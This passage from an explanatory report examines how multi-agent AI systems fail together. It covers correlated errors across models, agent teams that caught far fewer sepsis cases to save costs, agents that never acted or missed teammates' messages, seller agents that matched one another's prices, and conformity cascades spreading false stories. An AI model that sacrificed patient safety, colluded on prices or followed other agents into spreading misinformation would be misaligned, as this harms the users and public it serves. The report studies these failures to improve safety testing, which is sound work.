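Now suppose the uses come in batches that share an input, such as a popular web page that many people ask the model to summarize. Either every copy of the model that reads the page responds harmfully, or none does.

| Uses per batch | Batches | Expected harmful responses | Chance of at least one | Harmful responses if one batch fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
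| 1 | 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.001% | 1,000,000 |

Someone worried about harm from a single response, such as instructions for making a poison, would prefer the last row. Someone worried about more failures in one day than people could repair would prefer the first.

The arithmetic also needs the right failure rate, which small tests can't supply. If a model gives no harmful responses to 1,000 test queries, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent (with 95 percent confidence), or 30,000 harmful responses in ten million uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to extrapolate from small tests. For each query, they estimated the probability of a harmful response instead of recording a single response. A query that produces harm once in 1,000 attempts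 will usually pass a single test, but if 5,000 people send it, they should get about five harmful responses. For n queries with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>,

chance of at least one harmful response = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce a harmful response. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities of such a response rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so a test of 900 queries can be used to forecast the risk from 90,000. For misuse such as requests for dangerous chemicals, 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

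The method assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries. The formula also assumes that the responses are independent once the queries are fixed. This is reasonable for copies in separate conversations, because each samples its words at random. But their failures become correlated when they receive the same input or are in the same situation, because they share the same parameters.

### Copies that fail together

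Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents built on the same model that started work on a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the shared code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and they wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Asking often is a sensible tactic for one agent, but it fails when every agent does it.

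*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* isolates the effect of correlation. In this 2026 experiment, groups of nine agents chose between two resources, A and B. A group could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. Each agent's prompt included a number. In one condition all nine members of a group saw the same number, and in the other they saw nine different ones. The full set of prompts was identical in both conditions, so only the grouping differed. For one model, total requests for A hardly changed (158 of 216, against 160), but mixing the numbers let nine of the 24 groups complete every job. If agents that see the same number always choose the same resource, no group with a shared number can complete every job, whatever the overall share of requests for A.

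Using models from different companies does not fully prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

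Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms ranked the same applicants and each interviewed the top quarter. The average applicant gets 20 × 0.25 = 5 interviews however the firms choose. If the firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3 percent, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75 percent would get none. Some of these rejections may be justified, since good recruiters would also agree to reject a badly qualified applicant, so the 20 percent doesn't measure shared mistakes alone.

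Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that all of them fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, supposes that a share π of questions defeats every model and that each model fails independently on the rest with probability α. Then

chance that all m models fail = π + (1 − π)α<sup>m</sup>

With π = 0.02 and α = 0.1, each model fails 11.8 percent of the time. If all failures were independent, five models would fail together about twice in 100,000 questions. Under the formula, they fail together twice in 100 questions, and adding more models can't bring the rate below that.

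Correlated errors reduce the effective number of votes in the same way. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between nine models' errors. By the design-effect formula for clustered answers, the nine models are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Panels of human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

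### Teams with a shared goal

Agents that work together also affect one another. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 consulting and software tasks to single agents and to teams. The teams achieved more of the business goals but followed ethical guidelines less well.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine that ran on the same model. The team's project manager split the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

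No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up for savings. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only the 27 needed to reach 95 percent would cost an average of 0.27 × $4,000 + 0.73 × $500 = $1,445 per patient.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6 and 5 or less for the other two. The second task was to write a program that recommends news articles, and the safety score was the share of recommendations that weren't misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

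Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams across all five models. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so the behaviors account for 84 percent of the original gap. On the news task they account for 16 percent, which could be due to chance. The researchers didn't assign the behaviors at random, so something else, such as the manager's instructions, could have affected both the behaviors and the score.

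They did randomly assign several remedies. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Change to the team | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Manager writes a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

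Naming a safety lead closed the average gap on the sepsis task but did almost nothing on the news task without the document. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole program's safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work.

All five models came from Anthropic, and the safety scores reflect how safety was balanced against spending as well as competence. A team that missed more sepsis cases also spent less, so its program was worse on only one of the two goals. But tests of single agents alone would have been a poor guide to how the team would balance them.

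### One agent for each user

In those teams, all the agents had the same goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different users who share something scarce. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in the team could communicate:

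| Setting | Measure | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share testing machines before a release | Value of accepted changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients share a full clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

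In the fourth setting, groups of people ordered food or booked trips together, and one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The shared agent honored the request about twice as often as the teams did.

Part of the gap comes from agents that did nothing. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. Testing one agent alone couldn't reveal this, because it has no other agents to wait for. In the group orders, the special request nearly always went to the agent that completed the order, but it reached that agent in time in only 47 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The team then honored the request 73 percent of the time,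 compared with 46 percent in reruns without the rule.

Besides working alone, the shared agent had the advantage of seeing every user's request, but missing information doesn't fully explain the teams' failures. In the clinic scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all the facts in 80 percent of the cases that the team failed. With stricter instructions about booking, the clinic teams' success rate rose from 71 to 95 percent, above the 84 percent that the shared agent had reached without those instructions. A group of agents can therefore do better or worse than one agent, depending on rules that don't apply to an agent working alone.

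### Better stories, less variety

An AI system can benefit each user and still leave the group worse off. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people, who didn't know which writers had access to AI, rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1 percent and usefulness ratings, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0 percent. Less creative writers gained the most.

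The stories also became more alike. The researchers measured each story's similarity to the average of the others in its condition on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are modest, equal to 10.7 and 8.9 percent of the range among stories by people working alone.

Both results can be true because variety, like income inequality, describes only a group. Suppose ten people write stories with ten different plots, and readers rate the stories 5 out of 10 on average. If all ten writers then use the same plot suggested by an AI, and readers who each see only one story rate it 8, the average rating rises while the number of plots falls from ten to one.

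Later studies found the same pattern. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants in total. People working with AI did 0.27 standard deviations better on creative tasks, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) argues that this loss of diversity isn't inevitable. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI agents, tasks and users.

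Using several models instead of only GPT-4 may not restore the variety, because different models also give similar responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity of responses to 100 open-ended requests on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors seemed to compare time to either a river or a weaver.

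Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for responses to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, so a score of 0.71 between two models is weak evidence that their responses express the same idea. They still found some sameness. Pairs of responses in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and 80.5 percent of 750 new metaphors from 15 models compared time to a river.

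Unlike those two studies, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared models with people. It found that creative responses varied much less from model to model than from person to person. This supports the narrower conclusion that switching models restores only part of the variety that different people would provide.

There may be a similar conflict in science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 41.3 million papers, mostly from before language models. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations, but papers that used AI covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics. This doesn't show that science as a whole narrowed, because papers using AI made up only 0.75 percent of the total, and if scientists wrote them in addition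 to other papers, science covered at least as wide a range of topics as before. To show a contraction, researchers would need evidence that AI drew scientists away from other topics. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel, but they could still be more similar to each other as a group.

### Whether aligned systems make an aligned group

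A developer might argue that because each system is aligned, meaning it behaves as people intend, a group of them is aligned too. This argument also assumes that alignment carries over from the members to the group.

Tests of single systems support the first premise only for situations like those tested. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that the studies it reviews on groups of agents never established that each agent was perfectly aligned beforehand. A defender of the argument could therefore blame the sepsis teams' failures on individual coders, arguing that a fully aligned coder would have checked the whole program. This reply is reasonable, but it makes good conduct in a team part of what "aligned" means, so nobody can establish the first premise by testing agents individually.

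The second premise fails when agents react to one another. Suppose that 100 agents differ in how easily they follow others. The first posts a false story unprompted, the second posts it after seeing one other agent post it, the third after seeing two, and so on. Tested alone, 99 of the 100 behave well, but together all 100 post the story. If the second agent needed to see two posts instead of one, the spread would stop after the first agent, even though each agent would behave the same as before when tested alone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this example in 1978 to explain riots. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes similar tipping points in populations of AI agents. According to *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), the order in which agents speak can also matter, even when they all have the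 same ethical instructions.

The argument becomes valid for expected harm if the group's harm is the sum of its members' harms and each member behaves in the group as it did in the tests. To justify the second assumption, a developer would have to test each system on the inputs it will receive in the group, including other systems' messages and mistakes.

A claim about a group's chance of failure may also require evidence about whether the systems' failures are correlated. Even without such evidence, the chance that at least one system fails is at most the sum of the individual chances. If 100 systems each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing when used in the group, the chance of any failure is at most 1 percent. But the chance that all 100 fail could be as high as 1 in 10,000, since they might all fail on the same input. A developer who relies on several models to catch one another's mistakes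 needs evidence that they fail on different inputs.

Testing systems separately cannot rule out harms that arise only from their combined actions. In Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same goods, each trying to maximize its own profit. They used a public price list to match one another's prices to the penny, even when they could not exchange messages. Each agent's price could look reasonable on its own, so a regulator would have to examine the prices together. Tests of whole groups also have limits, because results can differ between tasks. Mythos Preview's teams had the largest safety gap of any model on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task.
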